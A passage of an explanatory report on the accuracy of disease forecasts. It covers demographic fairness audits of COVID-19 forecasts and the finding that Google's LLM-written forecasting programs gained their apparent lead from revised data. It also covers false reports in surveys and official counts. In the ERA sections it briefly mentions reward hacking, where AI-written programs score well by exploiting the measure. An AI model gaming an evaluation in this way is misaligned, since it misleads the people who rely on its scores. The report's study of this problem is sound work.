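These figures are averages over more than two years, and the factors varied widely during that time. Abrar and colleagues divided the period into seven phases, following the peaks and troughs in cases. The factor for the Black share was 2.130 in the first phase and 0.575 in the fifth. An auditor who saw only the overall factor of 0.976 would conclude that the share hardly mattered. The factor for the Hispanic share fell from 2.018 to 0.918 between the same two phases, and the factor for the Asian share ranged from 0.111 to 4.871 over the whole period.

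The reported margins of error are tiny and probably too small, because the regression treats about 1.5 million data points as independent. Each county contributes roughly 500 of them, and those share the same local outbreaks and reporting problems.

### Horizon, model type and mobility data

The next table shows how the gaps varied by type of forecast. Each of the first three columns of figures compares a county made up entirely of one group with an all-White county, and the last compares small towns and rural areas with large metropolitan areas. All differences are in the square root of the error.

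| Forecasts | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Small towns and rural areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | +29.8% | −6.3% | −77.2% | +13.3% |
| Four weeks ahead | +16.8% | 0.0% | −20.1% | +2.0% |
| Compartmental models | +23.5% | +0.9% | −53.7% | +6.6% |
| Statistical models | +21.3% | −4.1% | −56.8% | +9.7% |
| Deep learning models | +19.3% | −9.0% | −28.3% | +4.4% |
| Ensembles | +18.3% | −5.0% | −42.9% | +5.3% |
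| Without mobility data | +31.2% | +6.8% | −64.9% | +8.8% |
| With mobility data | +18.5% | −5.1% | −42.9% | +5.8% |

The gaps narrow at longer horizons, even though the forecasts get worse. The square root of the error was 30% larger for four-week forecasts than for one-week forecasts. Four-week forecasts are difficult everywhere, and Abrar and colleagues think this difficulty outweighs the effect of biased case data.

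Compartmental models divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how many people move from one to the next. These models and the statistical ones often had wider gaps than deep learning models, which are large neural networks. However, teams chose their own methods, and those that chose deep learning may also have had better data or more staff, so the table does not show that switching methods would narrow a gap. The same caution applies to mobility data.

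Abrar and colleagues also built a public dashboard for checking individual models. It divides a model's error in counties where one minority is the largest group by its error in counties where White residents are the largest group. For counties where Hispanic residents are the largest group, one Iowa State model's median ratio ranged from 1.17 to 4.77 across phases and horizons. Another model's stayed between 1.23 and 1.33, so its errors were also uneven but more predictable. A health department could have made this comparison during the pandemic, since the forecasts and case counts were public, but the audit appeared two and a half years after the last forecast it covers. Abrar and colleagues want the Hub's modellers and CDC to report such figures alongside accuracy.

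### Conflicting evidence on phone data

Phone records under-represent older people and Black people, so using mobility data might make forecast errors more uneven. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2022), in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, tested this with two simple models of county cases in 2020. Both models had larger errors in counties that were more rural, older, poorer or less educated, or where fewer households owned smartphones.

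The correlations were weak, however. On a scale from −1 to 1, rurality and error correlated at 0.15 to 0.21, and income and error at −0.08 to −0.13. The study also measured errors as percentages of actual cases, so an error of one case counts for more in a small county. A forecast of three cases when there are two is 50% too high, while a forecast of 201 when there are 200 is only 0.5% too high. This may explain some of the higher error in rural counties.

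Erfani and Frias-Martinez did not run the same models without mobility data. They argued that the mobility data were a likely cause because two different models showed the same pattern. But both models also used official case counts, which the researchers acknowledge have biases of their own.

The Hub audit found narrower gaps among models that used mobility data, which seems to contradict the 2022 hypothesis. But *DemOpts* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which mobility data mostly improved forecasts for counties with smaller minority populations. Mobility data could improve forecasts overall and still help some counties more than others. To settle the question, researchers would have to run each model on the same counties and weeks with and without the data.

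### Flu forecasts and poverty in Dallas-Fort Worth

Scarpino, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance*, looked at income instead of ethnicity. They sorted 305 ZIP codes around Dallas and Fort Worth by poverty level into four groups of similar population. For each group, they built a model to forecast the next week's flu hospital admissions. The models used data from 2007 to 2012 on visits to volunteer doctors' practices, emergency visits for respiratory infections, and Google Flu Trends.

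The team tested the models by leaving out one week at a time and predicting it from the rest. With all three sources, the typical error was 1.39 admissions per million residents in the least poor quarter and 4.03 in the poorest. In a second test, which trained the models on the first 60% of the weeks, the errors were 1.44 and 2.64. The team also shuffled the ZIP codes into random groups 10,000 times and almost never found a gap as large as the real one. Errors were larger in the poorest quarter, but the predictions there were not consistently too high or too low.

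Part of this gap is expected because the poorest quarter had two to three times as many flu admissions. In the team's type of model, random variation grows with the square root of the count, so two to three times the admissions would mean about 1.4 to 1.7 times the error. The ratios were 2.9 in the first test and 1.8 in the second, so chance alone does not explain the gap. But as a share of admissions, the errors in the poorest quarter may have been no larger than elsewhere. A planner working out how many spare beds are needed would care about the error per resident, while someone judging the model might prefer the error as a percentage of admissions.

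Scarpino and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Flu rose and fell more uniformly across the poorest ZIP codes than across the others, which should have made it easier to forecast. They suspect that the data sources miss many poor patients, who may be less likely to visit a doctor's practice or search the web. They also suspect that uninsured people's non-emergency visits distort the emergency data. They had no patient-level data to test either idea.

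It is also unclear how much the newer data sources helped. Adding emergency visits and Google's estimates to the doctors' reports cut the error in the poorest quarter from only 4.04 to 4.03 in the first test, but from 5.12 to 2.64 in the second.

### County averages and missing cases

A county forecast is one set of numbers for everyone who lives there. The Hub audit can therefore show that forecasts were less accurate in counties where more Hispanic people live, but not that they were less accurate for Hispanic people. The errors in those counties could have come from unexpected outbreaks among non-Hispanic residents.

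Averages over large areas can also hide differences. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) audits a model that predicts which places people will visit next. When the researchers estimated accuracy from ZIP-code areas, it was 39.0% for White users and 33.5% for Black users, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. When they used counties to estimate the same model's accuracy, the figures were 38.3% and 35.1%, a gap of 3.2 points.

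Error per resident also depends on how much disease a county has. If every forecast is 10% too low, a county with twice as many cases per resident will have twice the error per resident. Abrar and colleagues did not control for each county's case rate, so some of the extra error in counties with larger Hispanic populations may reflect higher rates of COVID-19.

Missing cases have the opposite effect. Suppose two counties of equal size each have 200 infections in a week, but testing finds all of them in the first and only half in the second. If both forecasts are 10% below the recorded count, the errors are 20 and 10 cases, so the county with worse testing appears to have the better forecast. This may partly explain the low errors in counties with larger Black or Asian populations, although the audit has no data that could confirm it.

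Researchers can try to estimate the missing cases first, but this can create new bias. Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods*, tested two ways of doing so on data from 2020. The simpler method works backwards from deaths:

estimated cases = later deaths ÷ (fatality ratio × age factor)

With 10 deaths, a fatality ratio of 1% and an age factor of 1.25 for an older population, the estimate is 800 infections. But if poor access to care doubles the death rate in another county, 800 infections there lead to 20 deaths, and the estimate rises to 1,600. In the study, forecasting models trained on estimates from this method had a wider gap in error between majority-White and majority-minority counties. The other method, which uses both cases and deaths, kept the gap about the same or narrowed it.

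Abrar and colleagues left American Indians and Alaska Natives out of the Hub audit because these groups make up less than 1% of the population in 79% of counties. The audit therefore cannot assess forecasts for the population with the worst known records. The paper cites a CDC estimate that death certificates undercount COVID-19 deaths among American Indians and Alaska Natives by 33%, compared with 3% for Hispanic people.

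### Equal error as a measure of fairness

These audits treat forecasts as fair if their errors are similar across groups, a standard known as error parity. Smolyak and colleagues contrast it with measures that require predictions to be independent of group. Requiring independence would be a poor rule for disease forecasts, because an accurate forecast has to be higher for a community with more cases.

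Error parity also has weaknesses. The pinball loss combines errors in both directions, so it doesn't show whether a forecast is always too low or erratic, and these problems need different remedies. *Error Parity Fairness* (2022) tested published US COVID-19 projections and found signs that they ran relatively low in one demographic group of counties and were less consistent in the other. The paper presents this as a reason for further study, not as conclusive evidence.

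Errors of the same size can also have different consequences. Suppose an official has one spare medical team and two counties, and each forecast may be wrong by 20 patients. If the forecasts are 300 and 100, the official can safely send the team to the first county. If they are 110 and 100, an error could lead the official to send it to the wrong one. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* that when treatments such as ventilators are scarce, ranking patients correctly matters more than getting each predicted risk exactly right.

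DemOpts, the method that Awasthi and colleagues developed, tries to build error parity into the model. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. During training, DemOpts repeatedly runs a regression of the loss on the ethnic make-up of the counties. If a group's share is significantly related to the loss, the method increases the loss in proportion:

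adjusted loss = loss + |coefficient| × group's share × loss

If the loss is 2, the coefficient is 0.4 and the group makes up half of the county, the adjusted loss is 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.4. Training then puts more weight on reducing errors in that county. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the coefficient, the loss increases whether the group is associated with unusually large or small errors.

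Awasthi and colleagues tested the method on 2020 case counts from US counties and labelled each county by its largest group. The table shows the average error in cases per 1,000 residents.

| Largest group | Counties | Without DemOpts | With DemOpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.48 | 2.94 |
| Black | 127 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| Hispanic | 126 | 2.78 | 3.71 |
| White | 2,825 | 2.55 | 3.91 |

The method worked by the chosen standard, reducing the number of pairs of groups with significantly different errors from four of six to two. But it made the forecasts less accurate for every group. Errors became about 50% larger in White counties and six times as large in Asian ones, though the Asian result is based on only six counties.

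Awasthi and colleagues consider the increases in error small and acceptable in exchange for parity. A health department would find that hard to defend, because it would be giving every county a worse forecast. A journal version, *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), again concludes that DemOpts reduces differences between groups more than competing methods. Evaluations of such corrections should examine the error for each group as well as the gaps between groups.

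### Uneven errors in readable models

The Hub's statistical and compartmental models also had uneven errors, but not all statistical models are readable. One that Abrar and colleagues cite is a random forest, which averages too many decision trees for anyone to trace. The errors are therefore not clear evidence that readable models are as prone to bias as black boxes.

The smaller studies provide better evidence because their authors deliberately chose simple models. One of the two in Erfani and Frias-Martinez fits on a single line:

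growth in cases = β1 × movement in the past week + β2 × movement the week before + β3 × movement the week before that

Smolyak and colleagues predicted cases from the counts on the three previous days. The Dallas-Fort Worth models each added up the separate effects of their inputs. Anyone with some statistical training can follow these calculations, yet the errors were uneven in all three studies. An equation shows how much weight a model gives to reported cases, but not whose cases went unreported. Tsai, Arik and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting* (2022) that inequities in the data can carry over into the forecasts.

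Access to a model still helps find the cause of uneven errors. Scarpino and colleagues could refit their models with different data sources and see how the errors changed in each group. Abrar and colleagues had only the teams' forecasts. They could suggest causes for the larger errors in counties with more Hispanic residents, such as scarce testing or more complex patterns of spread, but they could not rerun the models to test these explanations.

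## Checking AI-written forecasts against archived data

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system that uses a large language model to write forecasting programs. In a test on the 2024/25 season, its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions scored 11% better than the CDC ensemble's. Two outside researchers checked the result against archived data and concluded that nearly all of the advantage came from a flaw in the test. ERA had worked with corrected hospital figures, while the teams behind the CDC ensemble had only the figures available at the time. The flaw was in the data, not in the code of ERA's best programs, which anyone could read.

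### How ERA writes a forecasting program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how ERA works. A user gives ERA a task, the data and a measure of success. A language model writes a Python program, and ERA runs and scores it. The model then receives the program with its score and output, and tries to write a better version. ERA keeps every version, so it can return to an earlier one when new versions stop improving.

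To choose which program to rewrite next, ERA calculates a priority for each one:

priority = rank score + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V)

The rank score is higher for programs that did better than the others, and n is the number of programs so far. V is a program's number of visits, counting the program itself and every later version descended from it. N is the sum of all the visits, and c is a constant that the team set to 1. The second part of the formula is larger for programs with few descendants, so ERA also explores ideas it has rarely tried.

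Suppose there are 100 programs with 400 visits in total, and rank scores run from 0 to 1. A program with a rank score of 0.95 and 19 visits has a priority of 0.96. A program with a rank score of 0.90 and one visit has a priority of 1.00, so ERA rewrites the second program next, even though its rank score is lower.

Users can add research ideas to ERA's instructions. For COVID-19, the team gave ERA short public descriptions of eight models from the Forecast Hub and had it rebuild them, then combine them in pairs. The successful hybrids often combined the average pattern of past seasons with a method that follows recent trends.

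### The test on the 2024/25 season

The task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. The team ran new searches throughout the season. In each search, ERA tried 2,000 programs and scored them on the preceding six weeks. The best program then forecast the following weeks. This avoids the common mistake of judging a program on the same weeks used to select it.

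ERA's mean WIS, an error measure for forecasts with ranges, was 25.9, against 29.1 for the CDC ensemble. ERA also scored better in most states and territories. Aygün and colleagues attributed the improvement to more accurate prediction. But they stated in their methods that they had used, for the whole season, the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, and ignored any differences from the data available on each forecast date.

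### How a later correction gives away the answer

Admissions figures often change after publication because some reports arrive late and hospitals reclassify others. These revisions matter when researchers test a new model retrospectively, running it on past weeks as if the outcomes were unknown, and compare it with forecasts that teams filed in real time. The comparison is fair only if the model receives the data snapshot from each forecast date. Using corrected figures causes information leakage, which means the model has information that no forecaster had at the time.

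Suppose admissions in a state are growing by about 20% a week, and a quarter of the reports for the latest week are late. Two forecasters use the same rule, which assumes the last weekly change will repeat. One applies it at the time, and the other applies it at the end of the season.

| Data used | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Forecast for week 4 | Error if week 4 is 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
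| Figures on forecast day | 100 | 120 | 108 | 97 | 73 |
| Figures at the end of the season | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 3 |

On forecast day, admissions seem to have fallen by 10%, so the rule predicts a further fall. In the corrected figures, admissions rose by 20%, so the same rule predicts another rise and looks far more accurate in the later test. The second forecaster never sees the figure for week 4, but already has the late reports, which show that the wave is still growing.

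Corrected data can also affect which program a search selects. A program working in real time can allow for missing reports by widening its forecast range or raising the latest figure. A search on corrected data doesn't reward these adjustments, because the reports are no longer missing. ERA's six-week scoring periods also used corrected data, so its searches may have favoured programs that would rely too heavily on real-time figures.

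### Sorting the forecasts by the size of the correction

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined the test using forecasts that ERA's developers gave them on request. The comparison covered 1,430 cases, each a single state or territory on one forecast date. For each case, Bracher and Funk measured how much the latest figure available on that date later changed.

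The table shows ERA's mean WIS divided by the CDC ensemble's. A value of 0.69 means that ERA's score was 31% better.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of cases | ERA's score relative to the CDC ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| More than 1%, up to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| More than 5%, up to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| More than 10%, up to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
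| All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the figure hardly changed, the two tied. ERA's lead was by far the largest where the corrections were largest.

A small percentage correction can still involve many patients (4% of 1,000 admissions is 40), which could help explain ERA's large lead in the middle rows. Bracher and Funk therefore also grouped the cases by how many patients the figure changed. ERA was 1% worse than the CDC ensemble where the figure changed by at most one patient, and 19% better where it changed by more than 25. Across the 61% of cases where it changed by ten or fewer, ERA's lead was only 2%.

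The nine cases with the largest corrections, 0.6% of the 1,430, produced about 20% of ERA's gain over the CDC ensemble. In those nine, the mean WIS was 88 for ERA and 189 for the ensemble, a total difference of 909 points. Over all the cases, ERA's average lead of 3.2 points adds up to about 4,580. Without the nine, ERA would still have led by about 9%, so the pattern across all the cases is better evidence than these nine.

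The timing of the gain suggests the same thing. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of it, with a mean WIS of 49 for ERA and 73 for the CDC ensemble. Figures from the holiday season are especially prone to revision. Some of the nine cases may fall on this date, so their share of the gain may overlap with this 28%.

Bracher and Funk concluded that leakage explains virtually the whole gain, though they still found it impressive that ERA matched the CDC ensemble. Their evidence is strong but indirect, because they compared stored forecasts and did not rerun ERA's programs on the archived data. Cases with small corrections may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having fewer people ill. A rerun would show how ERA would have scored with real-time figures. It might have scored worse than the CDC ensemble, since its searches had never used incomplete data.

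The same doubt applies to other results in the study. ERA's versions of the eight Hub models beat six of the originals, and 14 of its programs beat the CDC ensemble in a three-week test in April 2025. The Hub teams had filed their forecasts in real time, while ERA again had the data from 1 May.

Bracher and Funk promised to link to any reply from ERA's developers, but their paper contains no such link.

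### Why reading the code did not help

*Nature* published the ERA study in May 2026, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the referees' reports and the developers' replies. One referee praised ERA for producing code that experts can read and check, unlike many black-box systems. Another objected that code open to inspection may still be hard to understand and validate. A third worried that ERA might find ways to get undeserved high scores. The developers replied that people must examine the code to prevent this, and said they had examined it for the examples in the paper.

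None of the referees' reports mentions data revisions. A program that reads the latest admissions figure has the same code whether the figure was available on the forecast date or comes from a file that the agency corrected months later. A reader has to ask about the file's date to notice the difference.

Charts of the forecasts offered better clues. One referee asked to see where and when ERA had gained most, in case it had been lucky. After seeing the new charts, the referee thought ERA's clearest advantage was that its ranges were narrower and still usually contained the outcome. Bracher and Funk noticed in the published charts that the CDC ensemble's forecasts for Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico repeatedly failed to line up with the figures for the weeks just before, as if the forecasters had been looking at different data.

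The developers had guarded against other kinds of leakage. In another test in the same study, they avoided newer language models partly because the answers might have been in those models' training data. Revisions were also a well-known problem in other fields. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014) found that revisions account for a sizable share of economic data's apparent power to predict returns on US government bonds. According to Bracher and Funk, studies that use Hub archives regularly make the same mistake, and many mention corrected data only as a limitation, without measuring the effect.

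### The records that exposed the error

Readers of the ERA paper could learn from its methods that the team had used later data, but not how much this mattered. Measuring the effect required several records. The Hub had kept the CDC ensemble's forecasts with their dates, so nobody could have adjusted them after the outcomes were known. Data snapshots showed which figures forecasters had on each date. Files from ERA's developers contained its forecasts for every case. Without these files, Bracher and Funk would have had only the suspicious charts and the unusual result for 28 December, which they considered suggestive but not conclusive.

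Auditors usually ask for access to the model, but with these records, Bracher and Funk did not need to run ERA or understand its programs. Google has since put the data online, and Bracher and Funk have published their analysis code, so others can repeat the check.

They recommend testing new models in real time wherever possible. But that takes a whole season, and a health department may need to choose a model sooner. A retrospective test is still useful in that case if researchers reconstruct the data that was available on each forecast date. Software that retrieves and freezes dated copies of data for this purpose is beginning to appear.

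### A real-time test in 2025/26

Google had begun a real-time test before the re-analysis appeared. Google Research (2026) reports that the company began filing weekly flu forecasts for every US state in November 2025. It joined the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections, late that year. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists the Google model among the contributors, which is an official record that Google was taking part early in the season.

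*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) found that an ensemble of AI-written programs consistently matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases. Later corrections to the data cannot have leaked into these forecasts, because Google filed the forecasts before the corrections existed.

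The real-time result does not confirm the earlier 11% gain, because both the system and the scoring had changed. Google had substantially revised the system, which now combined several programs instead of selecting one. It ranked the new forecasts by WIS on a logarithmic scale, where predicting 100 admissions instead of 200 counts about as much as predicting 1,000 instead of 2,000. The earlier comparison did not use a logarithmic scale, so large states and peak weeks had more influence. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that logarithmic measures prevented reward hacking, in which a program gets a good score by exploiting the measure instead of doing the task well.

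Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, consulted on the project and co-wrote the paper. Outsiders can recalculate the scores from the dated files in the hubs, so they do not have to rely on the leaderboards.

The season is good evidence that AI-written programs can compete with the best human teams, but weaker evidence that they will outperform those teams next winter. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the performance of flu models varied by season and that no type was consistently best.

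### False figures in an honest archive

Archived data show that a test used the wrong figures, but not whether anyone did so to mislead. Bracher and Funk did not accuse ERA's developers of cheating, and the developers had disclosed the date of their data. But a company could use corrected figures on purpose to exaggerate its model's accuracy, and the forecasts and scores would look the same. Officials might then adopt a model that performs worse in use than it did in the test.

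Snapshots also cannot show whether hospitals delayed reports on purpose, or whether the reports were true when filed. If a hospital permanently conceals admissions, they never appear as a revision, so Bracher and Funk's analysis would count the figure among those that hardly changed.

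## False reports: field observations and simulations

Finding a false report that nobody corrects requires comparing it with an independent measure of the same thing. Researchers and auditors have done this for mask wearing, nursing-home deaths and national death tolls, and found some very large gaps. They did not need access to any forecasting model, because the figures were wrong before a model could use them.

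### Masks that people said they wore

Kenya made masks compulsory in April 2020 and enforced the rule with harsh fines. *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared what people near the Ugandan border said about wearing masks with what observers saw. The team interviewed 1,960 people by phone about their trips to public places, and observers recorded 9,533 people in 71 villages and 10 weekly markets. People said they never wore a mask in only 12% of the answers, but nearly 90% of those observed had none.

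People who said they wore a mask "sometimes" may have been telling the truth, which could explain some of this gap. But 76% said "always", while observers saw only 5% wearing a mask correctly and another 6% carrying one or wearing it wrongly. The interviewers and observers also reached different people, so nobody can tell which respondents gave false answers. Women made up almost 70% of those interviewed and about 40% of those observed, but this does not explain the gap, which was more than 75 percentage points for both sexes.

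The team found a similar gap in Uganda. In *Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda* (2024), 94.7% of respondents said they had worn a mask in public places in the past week. When asked about walking around their own village, 63% said they had worn one. Observers in the same district saw 0.9% of people with a mask. After the government gave out free masks, that share rose only to 1.9%.

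Researchers can also hide each person's answer by using a list experiment, as *Unmasking the truth* did in phone surveys in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh. One group hears a list of activities and says only how many of them they have done. A second group hears the same list with mask wearing added. If the averages are 2.5 and 2.9, about 40% of people wear masks. The method works less well if many people have done none of the activities, because an answer of zero reveals that the person does not wear a mask. In Bangladesh, 30–40% of respondents in both groups answered zero.

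People may give false answers to avoid a fine, but also to please the interviewer or because they are not paying attention, so false answers are not always manipulation. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) raises inattention as a possible explanation for alarming survey answers about household cleaners.

### Deaths missing from New York's nursing-home count

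New York's health department published the number of nursing-home residents who had died of COVID-19, but left out those who died after a transfer to hospital. The state's attorney general exposed the omission in January 2021. Her staff had contacted 62 homes, about a tenth of the total, according to ProPublica's *Cuomo undercounted nursing home deaths by as much as 50%, report finds*. AARP's *New York Has Dramatically Undercounted COVID Nursing Home Deaths, Report Finds* reports that the homes had recorded 1,914 deaths and the state 1,229. The department had missed 36% of the deaths recorded by these homes.

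The department replied that it counted deaths by where they happened. The health commissioner, Howard Zucker, objected to the word "undercount" because the state's total number of deaths had not changed. He then released preliminary figures that raised the number of nursing-home deaths from 8,505 to 12,743 (Law360, *NY Health Officials Underreported COVID-19 Deaths, AG Finds*). He was right about the total, so a forecast of all deaths in the state would not have been affected, but a forecast of deaths among nursing-home residents based on the published figures would have been about a third too low. The attorney general also found that some deaths inside the homes were missing, which the department's counting rule cannot explain.

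The New York State Comptroller later confirmed the omission. The office's *Use, Collection, and Reporting of Infection Control Data (Follow-Up)* (2023) found that the department failed to account for about 4,100 deaths between April 2020 and February 2021 and often presented data in a way that misled the public. FOX 5 NY's *Cuomo administration undercounted nursing home deaths, audit says* reports that the department had counted 13,147 deaths internally when its published count was 9,076.

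The omission is proven, but the auditor was more careful about whether it was intentional. WBFO's *State comptroller confirms under reporting of pandemic nursing home deaths* (2022) reports that the auditor attributed the lack of openness at first to poor data and later, for certain periods, to "a deliberate decision". By December 2023 the department had fully carried out only one of the auditor's four recommendations to it.

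### Undocumented changes to US federal data

In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) documented a different kind of change. They compared more than 200 federal health datasets with older copies in the Internet Archive. Nearly half had changed between late January and late March 2025, and only 15 of the altered datasets carried a note disclosing the change. In most cases, the change replaced the word "gender" with "sex". The agencies did not explain the changes, which may have been meant to comply with a presidential directive.

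The comparison covered only wording, so it is not evidence that anyone altered disease counts. Labels still matter because sex and gender are different, and an analyst who trusts a wrong column title will misread the data. However, *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025) reports that the new word made the description more consistent in a quarter of the altered datasets. Nobody could check the many datasets that had no archived copy.

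Data can also stop arriving. Researchers from three US universities compared the latest update of 82 CDC databases, all previously updated at least monthly, with each database's stated schedule. In October 2025, 38 of them were out of date without notice, AJMC (2026) reports. Most of these had been out of date for more than six months, and most concerned vaccination, according to Scimex's *Under the Trump Administration, US health data collection is faltering*. The reasons for the pauses are not established. A program that carries the last value forward would treat a pause as a stable situation.

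### Suspected manipulation of national counts

Many countries' COVID-19 figures came under suspicion. Most of the published evidence is statistical and much weaker than the evidence from New York, because nobody compared the figures with the original records.

One kind of test looks for too little random variation. If infections occur independently at an average of 100 a day, the count should fall between 90 and 110 on only about two-thirds of days. Real outbreaks come in clusters, which makes counts vary even more. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (2020) searched official figures for series smoother than independent infections would produce. Such a series may mean that somebody invented the numbers, or that an office processes a fixed number of test results each day, however many arrive. A fixed daily number also makes the data less useful for surveillance,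 even if nobody lied about the total.

Another test uses Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of numbers that grow exponentially. About 30% of such numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Balashov, Yan and Zhu (2021), in *Using the Newcomb–Benford law*, found larger departures from the pattern in countries with lower scores on an index of democracy, income and health care, and they call the test a first screening. Kennedy and Yam (2020), in *On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures*, found that the law largely held across countries and that the exceptions "can be readily explained". *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* notes that for the law to apply, the largest figure should be about 10,000 times the smallest, and that growth stops being exponential when a country brings an outbreak under control. A country that acted quickly could therefore fail the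 test even if its figures were honest.

*Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (2020) draws a stronger conclusion from statistical comparisons of regimes, but concedes that a low official toll is not direct evidence of manipulation. For example, richer democracies can afford more tests and so find more cases.

Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the expected level, is a better check because it does not depend on how a country defines a COVID-19 death. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* divided excess deaths by official COVID-19 deaths. The ratio was 2.1 in Mexico and 2.7 in South Africa and Peru. Peru then broadened its definition and revised its past figures, which lowered its ratio to 1.0. A large gap can therefore come from a narrow definition. Excess mortality is also an imperfect measure. Belgium, which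 is known for accurate reporting, had a ratio of 0.6, probably because fewer people died of flu.

South Africa's official weekly death counts still correlated with its excess deaths at 0.93, so a model could forecast the official series well while greatly underestimating the actual number of deaths.

Governments may also keep quiet about an outbreak. In *Digital epidemiology and global health security; an interdisciplinary conversation* (2019), Tim Eckmanns, an epidemiologist at Germany's public health institute, recalls from his time at the World Health Organization that few countries directly provided all the information they had. He says that Guinea's authorities knew something was wrong before they reported Ebola in 2014. HealthMap, a website that scans online sources for outbreaks, had detected the outbreak nine days before the official notice. This is one expert's account, and a delay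 could have several causes.

Web monitoring at least makes it harder to stay silent about outbreaks. The WHO-led system EIOS detected 80% of the health events that 28 African countries reported to WHO, and half of the events earlier than the official report, according to *Interdisciplinary human-centric architectural framework for One Health surveillance, early warning, and response* (Alzahrani, Alshammari and Kostkova, 2026). But web data can mislead. Eckmanns's co-author Stephen Roberts recalls that Google data falsely pointed to a US cholera outbreak in 2007, after Oprah Winfrey chose *Love in the Time of Cholera* for her book club.

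### Automated accounts in social-media data

Health researchers have used Twitter posts to track habits and attitudes, but automated accounts (bots) can distort their findings. Critics of Google Flu Trends feared a similar distortion of search data. In *E-Cigarette Surveillance With Social Media Data*, Allem, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) collected 6.2 million tweets about e-cigarettes. They used the program BotOrNot, which scores accounts from 0 to 1 on features such as how their posts spread, whom they follow and how they use words, and treated a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of a bot.

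Bots wrote about quitting smoking more than people did. The odds that a hashtag was "#quitsmoking" were 2.3 times as high for bots as for people, and quitting was part of one of the main topics in the bots' posts but of none in people's posts. An agency that counted every tweet would have overestimated how much people discussed e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking. The study measured this difference well but did not identify who ran the accounts, so a deliberate campaign can only be suspected.

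Some automated posts are accurate. *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* found that bots made up as many as 22% of the accounts it studied and mostly shared news about cases, deaths and vaccines. Even accurate posts can distort the results of a system that counts each mention of a disease as a sign of illness or concern.

Estimates of the proportion of bots differ widely. *Unraveling the Use of Disinformation Hashtags by Social Bots* classed 14.8% of accounts in COVID-19 discussions as bots, using a strict threshold of 0.8. *The Mutual Influence of the World Health Organization (WHO) and Twitter Users* used another program with a threshold of 0.5 and removed 67%. The two studies collected different tweets, so some of the difference may reflect a real difference in the proportion of bots.

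Removing suspected bots also removes some real people's accounts. The program in the second study correctly classifies about 92% of bots and 93% of other accounts. If 100 of 1,000 accounts were bots, it would flag 92 bots and about 67 people, so 42% of the deleted accounts would be genuine. If those people tweet unusually often because they are worried or ill, deleting their accounts biases the data. Such checks are now harder for outsiders because Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023.

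### What a survey cannot show by itself

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, the 400 who wear masks say so, but 60% of the other 600 also claim to wear one. The authority would count 760 mask wearers instead of 400, so it needs an independent measure of mask use.

| True behaviour | Say they wear a mask | Say they do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear a mask | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Do not wear a mask | 360 | 240 | 600 |
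| **Total** | **760** | **240** | **1,000** |

The survey shows 760 mask wearers, and only 53% of them are telling the truth. Nothing in the answers reveals this, because 760 honest wearers would have produced the same result. If the authority knew the rate of false claims, f, it could correct the survey:

true share = (reported share − f) / (1 − f)

With f = 0.6, the estimate is (0.76 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 40%, which is correct. But a guess of 0.5 gives 52% and a guess of 0.7 gives 20%, so a small error in f causes a large error in the estimated rate of mask wearing.

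Observers can check the reported rate of 76% by watching 200 randomly chosen people. If they see 80 masks, the estimate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, which is clearly incompatible with the reported rate. The authority can then calculate that about 60% of people without masks had claimed to wear one.

Hospital admissions are a less direct check. Suppose the town's region would have 100 admissions a week if nobody wore a mask, and that each percentage point of mask wearing prevents one. The authority expects 24 admissions based on the survey, but hospitals report 60. Something is wrong, but the cause could be a more infectious strain rather than false reports.

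### A simulation of strategic reporting

*Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates false reporting in surveys as a signalling game, a game-theory model in which one side knows something and chooses what to tell the other. Each week people report whether they are vaccinated and wear masks. Unvaccinated or unmasked people may gain from lying, for example by keeping access to a workplace. A health authority decides how far to believe the reports, checks them against hospital admissions and issues recommendations.

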